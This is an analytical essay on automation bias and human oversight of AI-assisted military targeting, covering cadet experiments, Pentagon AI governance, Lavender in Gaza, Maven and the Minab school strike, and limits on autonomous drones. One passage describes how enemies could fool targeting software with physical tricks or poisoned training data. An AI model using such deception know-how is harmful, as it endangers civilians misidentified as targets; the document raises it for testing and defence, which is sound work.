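In May 2025, Kahn and her co-authors ran something close to a planted-error test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each cadet judged ten pictures, with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, the cadet then received advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. About half of the advice was wrong.

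The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison covers the five easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the answer from the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of those rounds (20 of 516), and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592).

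Those rates include rounds in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. When the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent range 4.4 to 12.1) and civilians 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3), after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The uncertainty is considerable, but the ranges do not overlap.

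Military education may explain the difference, though the researchers say they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, but in the statistical model neither that knowledge nor skill in the practice rounds predicted who would follow bad advice. The cadets were volunteers, 236 of the 529 invited, who earned a small course credit and were not under fire during the experiment.

Both groups also seemed to trust the AI too little. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, which means preferring one's own judgement to a machine's advice even when the machine is reliable. Cadets were better than civilians at resisting bad advice, but they rejected good advice about as often. They kept their own answer despite correct advice in 44.4 per cent of the easier rounds, compared with 45.1 per cent for civilians.

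The 44 per cent figure probably overstates the cadets' distrust. They played 1,180 easier rounds in total and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or some 519. The published total is 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who gave the right answer first and kept it would count as averse to the algorithm. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

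Distrust can still do harm, and the harm depends on what the software is advising. An officer may let a launcher escape if he wrongly dismisses a proposed target, or kill patients if he dismisses a warning that the target is a clinic. Kahn and colleagues count the USS Vincennes as a case of people rejecting correct information from a machine.

The cadets paid more attention than the civilians to what they were told about the adviser's testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in training. The civilians changed theirs in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent respectively. In this experiment the description was no guide to accuracy, because the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other one. Paying attention to test results is a good habit, but officers who do so will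 depend heavily on whoever describes the testing to them.

Two features of the task probably made it easier than work at a targeting screen. The cadets saw wrong advice often, which tends to keep people alert, and they gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. An analyst using Maven starts from a yellow box the software has already drawn. A commander could copy the experiment by having one analyst in each cell judge the image before the box appears. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests people resist bad advice best when the software's design makes them verify it, and that simplistic or demanding explanations from the software can increase misplaced trust.

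### Knowledge, motive and hurry

The civilians came from a larger survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore increase an officer's trust in AI.

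The survey is less informative about real experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the quiz questions on AI correctly. It also tested the general public, on the grounds that identifying an aircraft from a guide takes no special background. That reasoning does not extend to judging whether a truck belongs to a supply unit, which does require such a background.

Experience of the task may matter more than knowledge of AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three others tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker signs of bias. The survey suggests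 that many participants had no incentive to check the advice properly. A targeting officer usually has that incentive, but may care less by the 300th target of the night than at the first.

Researchers have not settled whether time pressure makes automation bias worse. The usual theory is that time pressure uses up attention, so people rely more on the machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that experimental results conflict. Rice and colleagues found in 2008 that people under time pressure relied more on automation, while Rieger and Manzey found in 2022 that they relied on it less. The effect may depend on the task. The cadet experiment doesn't resolve this, because its main results do not compare the 7-second limit with the 10-second one.

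An army therefore has to plant errors among targets arriving at 60 an hour and count how many its own reviewers catch, because they may not behave like the people studied in hospitals or classrooms. Reviewers who rely less on the software at that speed aren't necessarily more accurate, since they may just be guessing.

### When supervision becomes a formality

ARI, an American group that campaigns for rules on AI, argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that this kind of supervision fails when decisions must be made quickly. As operators get less time for each decision, they trust the software more and examine its proposals less, until they "approve rather than decide". The formal chain of command stays the same, but the software now chooses the targets. ARI's main evidence is the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, in which the crew that hit the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide.

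The argument is strong where the operator has only a few seconds and no information except the machine's output. It is weaker for fast targeting in general, because ARI assumes that hurry increases automation bias, and experiments on this have had mixed results. Poor training, as well as the short time, contributed to the Patriot losses. Even so, an operator who has time to look only at the recommendation can't check it, whether or not he trusts the software.

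ARI also points out that an enemy will try to deceive the software. Researchers have made an image-recognition program misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign by sticking a few pieces of tape on the stop sign. An enemy might likewise alter a civilian vehicle so that the software mistakes it for a launcher, or corrupt the pictures the software learns from. A person who looks at the scene itself may notice the mistake, but one who sees only the word "launcher" on a map cannot. An inspector should include such tricks among the errors he plants.

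ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, so that the human has a real role. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not cover defences that must respond immediately. ARI bases the figure on research into how quickly people grasp a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds can't form even a minimal picture of the situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds.

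An operator can't find out who lives in a house in five seconds, though that may be long enough for a driver to notice a lorry in the next lane. Five seconds also looks too short by ARI's own account of Patriot, in which an operator with ten seconds or less can't take in a recommendation and override it. ARI calls the five-second rule a minimum and says it would have to come with training, a screen that shows the basis for each recommendation, and commanders who expect their staff to question recommendations. But a manufacturer could meet the legal requirement by disabling the "approve" button for five seconds, and officials could then describe the result as human control.

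The other proposal in *Hands on the Trigger* is harder to satisfy as a mere formality. It would require the supplier to document, before the Pentagon signed a contract, how it had tested the system, what data it had used, the system's known failures and its suitable uses. A reviewer who knows that the software confuses hay trailers with launchers at dusk can look for that mistake, even if he has only 36 seconds.

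People who favour more automation can reply that software should be compared with tired officers under fire, rather than with a rested analyst who has three hours to decide. Such officers also make mistakes, as the crew of the Vincennes did. If software makes fewer, insisting on a human decision could lead to more deaths. This is a reason to test both with the same planted errors before choosing between them.

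Software can also add checks, for example by comparing every target with public maps and flagging any that lie on or near a school, clinic or place of worship. It would work equally well at any hour, and a public map is often independent of the military record. In the invented list, 970 targets are left after the first check, 20 of them wrong because of the old record. If the map comparison flags 12 of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound targets, a reviewer has about 60 files to look at. In two hours he could spend two minutes on each, compared with about seven seconds each if he had to review all 970.

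But 8 wrong targets would then go forward without a flag, and reviewers may take the absence of a warning as proof that a target is safe to strike. Psychologists call this an error of omission, and the cadet experiment could not measure it because the cadets could change an answer only after receiving advice. Public maps have gaps, and an enemy may be able to edit one so that an ammunition store appears as a school. A match should therefore lead a person to check the target again, rather than cancel the strike automatically. Reviewers should also examine a random sample of the targets that the program didn't flag.

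### The GAO review of October 2026

A 14 October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined how the Pentagon oversees its AI. The GAO surveyed one official from each of 10 projects, whose tools did work such as recognising targets automatically, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that six of the 10 said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after forces began using it.

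The six may be the least worrying of these numbers, because a team that has looked for risks is more likely to have found some. The three are more serious, because a test measures one version of the software, with one group of reviewers, against one enemy. If the supplier updates the program or the enemy changes its camouflage, reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors, and without monitoring the first sign could be a strike on the wrong people.

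According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. The review covered only ten projects, from selected parts of the department, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Some projects were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know the plans for monitoring. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that the principles come from a memo and are not a binding instruction.

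The office that should help such projects is short of staff. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026, and that officials thought it unlikely they would fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A working council where the services could share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that time.

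Owen Daniels, of the Georgetown research centre CSET, told Military Times that human judgement over such a system requires people to understand its limits through testing and training. But Hegseth said in a speech in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

The GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staff shortage and give the council a charter that sets out responsibilities and how often it meets. The Pentagon accepted both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, eight days after the review appeared, according to a GAO representative.

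## Civilian harm in the Gaza and Iran wars

Outsiders who want to know how well reviewers catch errors in a real war have to work from leaked orders, interviews and unfinished investigations, because they cannot plant errors and count how many are caught, as an inspector can in an exercise. Israel's campaign in Gaza after October 2023 and the American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, have left an unusual amount of such material. Both militaries struck targets at a very high rate and reportedly used software to help find or sort them.

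Neither enemy was a peer. Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that ruled Gaza, had no air force, and Iran was far weaker than the United States. Israeli and American staffs therefore had chances to recheck targets that jamming and air defences might deny them in a war with China or Russia. The two campaigns are poor evidence of what a peer war would force commanders to do, but they are more useful for studying how staffs handle a long list of targets when much of the time pressure comes from their own side.

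### Israel's order of 7 October 2023

Hamas led an attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023 that killed about 1,200 people. The New York Times reported in December 2024, in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, that within hours of the attack the Israeli military issued an order letting mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians each. In earlier wars in Gaza, the newspaper found, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt. Officers could sometimes risk five civilian deaths, and the limit rarely reached ten.

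The order also let officers attack low-ranking fighters, who had not been a priority before. The casualty cut-off value rose while the military value of a typical target fell, which made the expected deaths harder to justify.

A further order on 8 October allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, a number that 25 strikes at the new limit would reach. Israeli officials described it as a cap, but an officer could also have read it as a quota to fill. The military removed the daily limit two days later. It tightened some of the other limits from November 2023, but according to the newspaper they stayed far looser than before the war. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed and said its forces had kept to the law.

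### The claims about Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account of Israeli targeting software in +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine. He relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that a program called Lavender rated how likely residents of Gaza were to belong to an armed group and had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected fighters. By their account, an officer often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving it, mainly to make sure the target was a man. They also said the army knew from a sample that about one name in ten was wrong.

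The Israeli military denied this, saying that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict over what Lavender does but less over the review, because an army can require an independent examination and officers can still finish it in 20 seconds.

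If the officers are right, a shortage of time explains little. One person could check 37,000 names at 20 seconds each in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At ten minutes each, the same work would take 31 people five weeks, and a large army could easily have spared them. But the extra time would help only if reviewers used it to examine new information, because checking that the target is a man catches none of the men whom the program has wrongly marked.

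### The defence from large-scale ground war

Geoffrey Corn, formerly the US Army's senior law-of-war adviser, and John Spencer, a specialist in urban warfare, defend Israel's change of limits in an article for JINSA, an American institute that favours close military ties with Israel. They argue that before October 2023 Israel treated Hamas as a counterterrorism problem, fought it mostly from the air, and left decisions about civilian deaths to a small number of people. It then sent about 100,000 ground troops against an estimated 30,000 to 40,000 fighters in a built-up area. In their view, a company commander under fire from a house can't wait for a higher headquarters to finish a damage estimate, so the authority to decide has to pass down to him.

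Corn and Spencer add that the New York Times blurred the difference between a cut-off value and the judgement of proportionality that an officer must still make when a strike falls below it. They also argue that "roof knocks", small explosives that Israel had dropped on buildings to warn people to leave, suited an air campaign fought without time pressure, but that military needs may rule them out in a ground war.

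Corn and Spencer's argument works well for troops fighting from street to street. It fits the order of 7 October less well, because the main ground invasion of Gaza began only on 27 October. For nearly three weeks, most of the strikes in Gaza came from the air, and an officer approving the bombing of a fighter's home was not under fire from that home. Corn and Spencer also value cut-offs because they pass risky decisions to more senior commanders. By that reasoning, raising the cut-off to 20 removed this protection from every strike with a forecast between the old limit and the new one. A change in the kind of war may explain why the limit rose, but not why it rose to 20 rather than eight.

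### Limits, time, data and software in Gaza

Published accounts of the war in Gaza include claims of looser limits, hurried review and software error, as well as bad data. The New York Times reported that officers often estimated the number of people in a building from mobile phone use across the neighbourhood and sometimes struck hours after anyone had last located the target.

These causes may account for very different numbers of deaths. In a hypothetical example, an army bombs 100 homes to kill one junior fighter in each. Every strike kills ten bystanders, as the staff forecast, and in ten cases the software has named the wrong man. The strikes kill 1,000 bystanders and ten misidentified men. Perfect software would have prevented ten strikes and saved 110 people, leaving 900 bystanders dead. Under a cut-off of five, all 100 strikes would have gone to a more senior commander, who could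 have refused them. If the New York Times and Abraham's officers are both broadly right, public debate has probably focused too much on Lavender's error rate and too little on the cut-off of 20.

Records of individual strikes could test this. If the number of deaths roughly matched the forecasts, and many forecasts were between five and 20, the looser limit would be the likelier cause. Deaths far above the forecast would point to bad data about who was in the building. When a strike killed the wrong man, investigators could check the program's data on him. If his telephone had belonged to a fighter a year earlier, the data were old, but if every entry was correct and his score was still high, the software was at fault. If hurry caused mistakes, they would be more common among targets that officers approved in seconds than among similar targets they studied for longer. Israel has not published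 such records.

### A thousand targets on the first day in Iran

US forces may have prepared many of the files for the first day's 1,000 or more targets before the war with Iran began. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that General Michael Kurilla, who led US Central Command until 2025, described a capacity that goes beyond prepared files. Kurilla said the command had built a system to strike over a thousand targets "dynamically" every 24 hours and that his successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, was using it against Iran. He did not say how many of the first day's targets were struck this way.

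Lyngaas, reporting for CNN, also cites several people familiar with the operations who said AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude, sifted the data and flagged potential targets for commanders. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the most specific account of the time this saved. In past conflicts, staffs took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review.

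Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. His statement is consistent with everything the other officials describe, since a person can decide on a target that software has proposed. No public account gives the number of targets that began as software proposals, or how often a person rejected one.

### The school at Minab

Shajareh Tayyebeh was a two-storey primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. It stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, on land that was once part of the base. According to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016 (cited in Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*).

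The Los Angeles Times reports that two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school building and its grounds on the first day of the war. Other accounts differ on the number and timing of the hits. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* reports two or possibly three hits, and a photograph caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* mentions two strikes about 40 minutes apart. But a munitions analyst consulted by Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, thought the images suggested simultaneous or nearly simultaneous strikes on the school and the base. The timing affects which checks could have helped, because somebody might have seen what the first missile had hit if the second came 40 minutes later, but not if the two arrived together.

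The death tolls also differ, and most of them come from Iranian officials. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva first reported 150 dead students. Shalev (2026) writes in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that Minab's prosecutor later gave a total of 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, though the categories listed add up to 155. Shalev also cites independent investigators, who counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. In March, the UN human rights chief cited "a reported 168" pupils, teachers, staff and others (OHCHR, *UN High Commisisoner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement*, 2026), whereas Iranian state media reported at least 168 dead children alone.

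In March, an Iranian-American journalist quoted by Fox News doubted the Iranian claims, which by then ranged from 168 to 180 deaths, because nobody outside the Iranian government had confirmed them and the number of visible graves did not seem to match. The US government had not confirmed any toll. The later counts of about 156 agree closely, and even the lowest figure makes the strike one of the deadliest American targeting mistakes in decades.

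### What investigators have said about the cause

Within days, US military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command. It has published no findings, so most of what is known comes from unnamed officials who took part and spoke to reporters for the Los Angeles Times article. They described small failures that added up.

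The earliest failure was an outdated database entry. Analysts had correctly recorded the site as part of a military compound years before, but nobody changed the entry after the school opened. Satellite images showed new walls and entrances by 2017, and a soccer pitch, painted walls and play markings by 2018. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database used for targeting. Lewis and colleagues had found the same pattern in many earlier incidents.

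In the last days before the war, the administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to settle the target list. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old label, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. The officials said some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it's not clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the work said the company has added a function since the strike that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for contradictions. The function has already caught some anomalies.

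Hegseth's cuts had also reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no member of such a team reviewed the school. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. The officials attributed the lack of one partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the specialists out of planning. Nobody has established that a review would have caught the mistake. A specialist who mapped schools near the base probably would have caught it, but one who received only the target file would have seen the same outdated label as everyone else.

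Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) makes a more damaging but less well supported claim. Citing CNN, it says that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, which has an interest in the story. If the report is accurate, at least one check worked but commanders overrode it, and a better database would not have prevented that.

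Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI, according to a short Military Times article, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Their warning is consistent with the officials' description of staff who relied too much on Maven, but it was about AI in general and can't establish what happened at Minab.

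### The UN mission's finding of recklessness

A UN fact-finding mission on Iran went further than the American officials, saying on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The mission interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, photographs and videos, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. It found that murals, signs and playgrounds identified the building as a school. It concluded that the American failure to update the database and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence", because US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a White House spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, had achieved nothing for human rights.

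In a passage quoted by Truthout, the mission says that the school was "the intended point of impact" and was not hit by a stray missile. That is consistent with the officials' account, since a missile aimed at a building wrongly listed as a naval facility would hit that building.

The two accounts differ on what the Americans knew. The mission inferred recklessness partly from public statements in which Trump and Hegseth dismissed measures to protect civilians. Those statements are some evidence of the climate in which staffs worked, but weak evidence about the officer who approved this target. The United States did not answer the mission's requests, so the mission judged his state of mind without an American account of what he had seen. If his file held a warning that the data were old, the finding of recklessness would be much stronger. If the only warning was in an unconnected system,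 he may not have known, and the fault would lie more with those who ran the databases.

On the same day, a strike hit a sports hall in Lamerd, another town in southern Iran. The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports 22 civilians killed and injured, while Truthout reports 22 killed and more than 100 wounded. The mission called this strike indiscriminate too, regardless of its intended target. Truthout reports that the weapon was a new missile said to scatter 180,000 tungsten pellets. The strike also damaged homes and a school nearby, so the choice of weapon may have mattered more than how the target was classified.

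### Which records would settle the cause at Minab

The Pentagon could largely separate the possible causes at Minab with records it should already hold.

| Possible cause | What public accounts support | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Looser limits | No published limit or forecast for this strike | The damage estimate and the rank of the officer who approved it |
| Less time per target | Officials say the demand for a massive first day cut the time for review | When each reviewer opened the file, and for how long |
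| Old data | American officials and the UN mission agree on it | The history of the database entry and the date of the newest image in the file |
| Software error | Officials describe too much trust in Maven; Palantir denies a fault | Maven's logs, and a second run with the entry corrected |

Old data is the best-supported cause of the strike. The limits on civilian deaths may therefore have been irrelevant, because staff who believed they were striking a naval building may have forecast no such deaths. But if the damage estimate included pupils, somebody would have accepted their deaths.

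Haste can't explain why the entry stayed wrong for about a decade, but it may explain why nobody caught the error before the strike. The Pentagon could test this by giving a new team the original file, mixed in with others, and an hour to review each one. If the team checks a recent image and rejects the school as a target, lack of time was probably part of the cause. If the team approves it, the procedure itself was inadequate. The United States chose the day of the attack, and the school, unlike a mobile rocket launcher, could not move. Commanders had a reason to hit Iran's forces before they could respond, but they could have left one doubtful building for the second day.

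The second run of Maven would show whether the fault lay only in the data or also in the software. If Maven drops the site once the entry says "school", it processed the false record correctly the first time. If it still recommends the site, the software is also at fault. Neither result would excuse staff who assumed, without finding out, that Maven checked the age of its data. A former Pentagon lawyer told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. The answer depends on what the staff had learned about the system.

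### Allies and legitimacy

A strike like the one on Minab may also reduce support for the attacker. Summers (2026) argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, an October article in War on the Rocks, that Western alliances have lasted partly because their members believe that law and independent scrutiny limit their use of force. Under British targeting doctrine, a lawyer advises on whether a strike could be lawful, and a policy adviser advises on whether the force should carry it out. Even a lawful strike can split a coalition, anger a country whose help is needed for a peace settlement, or lead a local community to stop passing on intelligence.

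Summers would let armies keep the software, but he thinks they can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed. He wants allied governments to agree now which judgements people must make, and to use the same technology to improve the checking. His argument is strongest for targets such as the school, where a second look would have taken a few hours at most. It is much weaker for a launcher that is firing on an ally's troops, because an ally that loses a battalion to slow approval will also think less of the alliance.

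Corn and Spencer, in the JINSA article, agree that legitimacy matters. For them, the main lesson of Gaza is that a campaign that looks illegitimate can turn tactical victory into strategic defeat. But they put much of the blame on journalists and campaigners who mistake a change of procedure for contempt for the law, and on enemies who encourage the mistake. In their view, an army that adds checks may gain no credit for them and should put more effort into explaining what it does. They have a point about public opinion, which responds more to pictures of the dead than to approval procedures. Military cooperation has also continued since Minab. Some foreign allies attended a Central Command symposium on reducing civilian harm in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

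The US command had not yet publicly explained its strike at Minab when allied officers met with it at a symposium in Tampa to discuss how to prevent such strikes. Unnamed sources quoted in an article carried by The Straits Times said Hegseth's advisers planned to hold back the Minab report until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was still going on, though officials had described the report as all but complete for several months. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft has a similar aim. Mark Esper, defence secretary in Trump's first term, said the country should acknowledge its mistakes and correct them.

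## Choosing which checks to keep and when to restore them

An analyst could probably have saved the school in Minab by taking a few minutes to look again at a satellite image, while another senior signature on the same outdated file would probably have changed nothing. A commander who has to cut checks in a peer war should therefore find out which errors each check catches before considering how long it takes.

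### Four questions about each check

For each check, the staff can ask which error it catches, whether another check catches the same error, what the force loses by waiting, and whether anyone could undo the harm if the error got through.

Suppose a staff spends ten minutes checking each target and has to cut that to four. A second analyst spends three minutes watching video that the first has already watched, and an officer spends three comparing the target with the commander's list, which the nominating officer has already done. Someone spends two minutes looking for people in a picture taken within the past hour, and a liaison officer spends two asking whether friendly troops are nearby. Dropping the first two checks saves six minutes and loses little, because both repeat earlier work. The other two stay because nobody else looks for newly arrived civilians or a stray patrol, and missing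 either can kill people. Shortening all four checks by 60 per cent would also save six minutes, but it would leave only 48 seconds each for the picture and the call about friendly troops.

When two checks duplicate each other, one can be dropped only while the other remains. The intelligence chief may drop the second analyst because the drone crew also watches the video, while the crew's commander tells the crew to rely on the analysts. One officer therefore has to maintain a list of all the checks. He also needs exercises with planted errors to find out what each check catches, because two checks that look alike may miss different errors.

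How much harm a delay does depends mostly on the target. Waiting an hour to hit a bridge often does none. But if one in ten of the remaining rocket launchers drives away during each minute of checking, a two-minute check lets 19 in every 100 escape. The staff may find some of them again, but their rockets may have killed soldiers in the meantime. Neither those deaths nor the deaths of civilians in a strike can be reversed. Asking whether the harm is reversible therefore settles the many cases in which waiting only loses time, but not the hardest ones, in which either waiting or firing could kill people.

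Lewis and colleagues sort the failures behind the 2,000 cases of civilian harm they examined into four kinds: information that didn't reach the people who needed it, poor knowledge of the civilians in the area, false assumptions, and ways of reducing harm that nobody considered. An extra approver would fix few of these. Lewis and colleagues want forces to track civilians as they already track friendly and enemy troops. A current map of where civilians are would improve several checks at once, so it should be among the last things a busy staff gives up. The staff can't drop a check that is the only feasible way to meet a legal duty.

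### Six limits on a delegation

A commander who gives up an approval step can still limit what the permission covers. Similar limits work for a lieutenant with a battery of guns and for drones that pick their own targets. An order for a group of such drones might let them attack rocket launchers inside a 10-by-4-kilometre box between 05.00 and 07.00, at most four times, and never within 500 metres of an inhabited building. A drone that lost its radio link for more than two minutes would have to fly home.

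The class of target affects how quickly a strike order goes out of date, because some objects are military objectives only temporarily. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to normal service before the weapon strikes. A rocket launcher is a military objective by its nature, so an order written the night before is less likely to be out of date.

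Limits on the area, duration and number of attacks reduce the damage from a fault nobody has noticed. If 30 civilian lorries cross the box every hour and the software mistakes one in 100 for a launcher, there is a 45 per cent chance that the drones will attack at least one lorry in two hours. If the permission lasted 24 hours and had no limit on attacks, they would attack about seven. The limit of four would stop them sooner, even if headquarters staff still believed the software was working.

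The 500-metre rule depends on an accurate map of inhabited buildings, and a camp that refugees put up yesterday won't be on it. It is harder to decide what the drones should do when they lose contact. If they go home, the enemy can turn them back by jamming, but if they carry on, the commander can't call them off. A commander might let them continue only in the emptiest part of the box, and only until 07.00.

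Several of these limits appear in *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which the group later revised. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself, and that it can't significantly change its mission limits without a person's involvement.

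### A judgement made hours before the strike

With such an order, people do much of their thinking before the battle. The officer who writes it at ten in the evening can study the map, consult a lawyer and ask an intelligence agency who uses the road. He may judge better then than at 06.30, with 36 seconds for each target.

But at ten in the evening he can't see the family that arrives at 06.15. Suppose families enter the box at random, one every five hours on average. Two hours after the officer last looked, there is a 33 per cent chance that at least one has arrived. After 20 minutes the chance is 6 per cent, so keeping permissions short and looking again before each renewal removes much of the danger. But people often flee when the shooting starts, so arrivals while the permission is in force will be more frequent than this average.

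Forces also have a legal duty to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful, and they are unlikely to notice this if nobody is watching the target. An early judgement can replace a later one where little changes in a few hours, as in an empty stretch of sea. On a road out of a besieged city, a person has to check just before the attack, or at least a sensor has to block the attack when people appear.

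In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) would build the human role around the earlier decision. They object to the common phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies machines with little autonomy and a person who micromanages them. They draw on Australian military doctrine, in which command means responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability, while control concerns the execution of orders. Their model is mission command, in which a commander states his purpose and the risk he will accept, then trusts subordinates to decide how to act.

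If a drone attacks a launcher at 06.30, a minute after jamming has cut its link, nobody controls the attack in the usual sense, because nobody can stop it. The officer who set its purpose and limits still commands it and answers for the result. Separating command from control in this way is realistic for war under jamming, but mission command relies on subordinates who notice when an order no longer fits. A lieutenant sent to destroy launchers should hold fire if a crew is surrendering beside one, even if the order doesn't mention surrender. A drone will do so only if somebody foresaw the case and the software can recognise it. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No" when they ask whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command. Commanders therefore need to give machines tighter written limits than they give officers.

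### A controller that adjusts the number of human checks

In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, writing at the US Army War College, propose setting the amount of human checking separately for each target. A small program, the controller, takes two numbers from 0 to 100: the AI's confidence that it has found a certain type of target, and the commander's risk tolerance, which the commander sets on a dial.

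The controller then picks one of three levels of human involvement. At the maximum, a person verifies the software's output at every stage. At the minimum, the software finds the target, chooses the weapon and checks for danger to civilians and friendly troops without anyone verifying the results. The moderate level works like the minimum, except that a person steps in if the identification or the risk assessment fails to meet a strict threshold. At all three levels, an officer makes the final decision to fire.

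The controller uses fuzzy logic, which lets a number belong partly to two categories. This avoids treating confidence scores of 74 and 76 very differently, as a fixed cut-off at 75 would. In the paper's example, a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half "low" and half "moderate", and a confidence of 66 as half "moderate" and half "high". That makes four combinations, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The programmer gives each combination a value of 0 for minimum involvement, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for maximum. The paper's text gives the value only for the first row below, so the other three are assumptions.

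| AI confidence | Risk tolerance | Weight | Involvement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| High | Moderate | 0.25 | 0 (assumed) | 0 |
| Moderate | Low | 0.25 | 1 (assumed) | 0.25 |
| High | Low | 0.25 | 0.5 (assumed) | 0.125 |

The products add up to 0.5. A result below 0.25 means minimum involvement and one above 0.75 means maximum, so this target gets the moderate level.

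The design depends on the confidence score being well calibrated, meaning the software is right about 95 per cent of the targets it scores at 95. Suppose it gives that score to 200 targets and the commander has set his dial to "moderate". Under the assumed values, all 200 get the minimum level of human checking. If the score is accurate, ten are wrong, and a final officer who catches 60 per cent of errors lets four through. If the software is right about only 60 per cent of the targets, 80 are wrong and he lets 32 through. An accurate score would have triggered more human checks in this second case.

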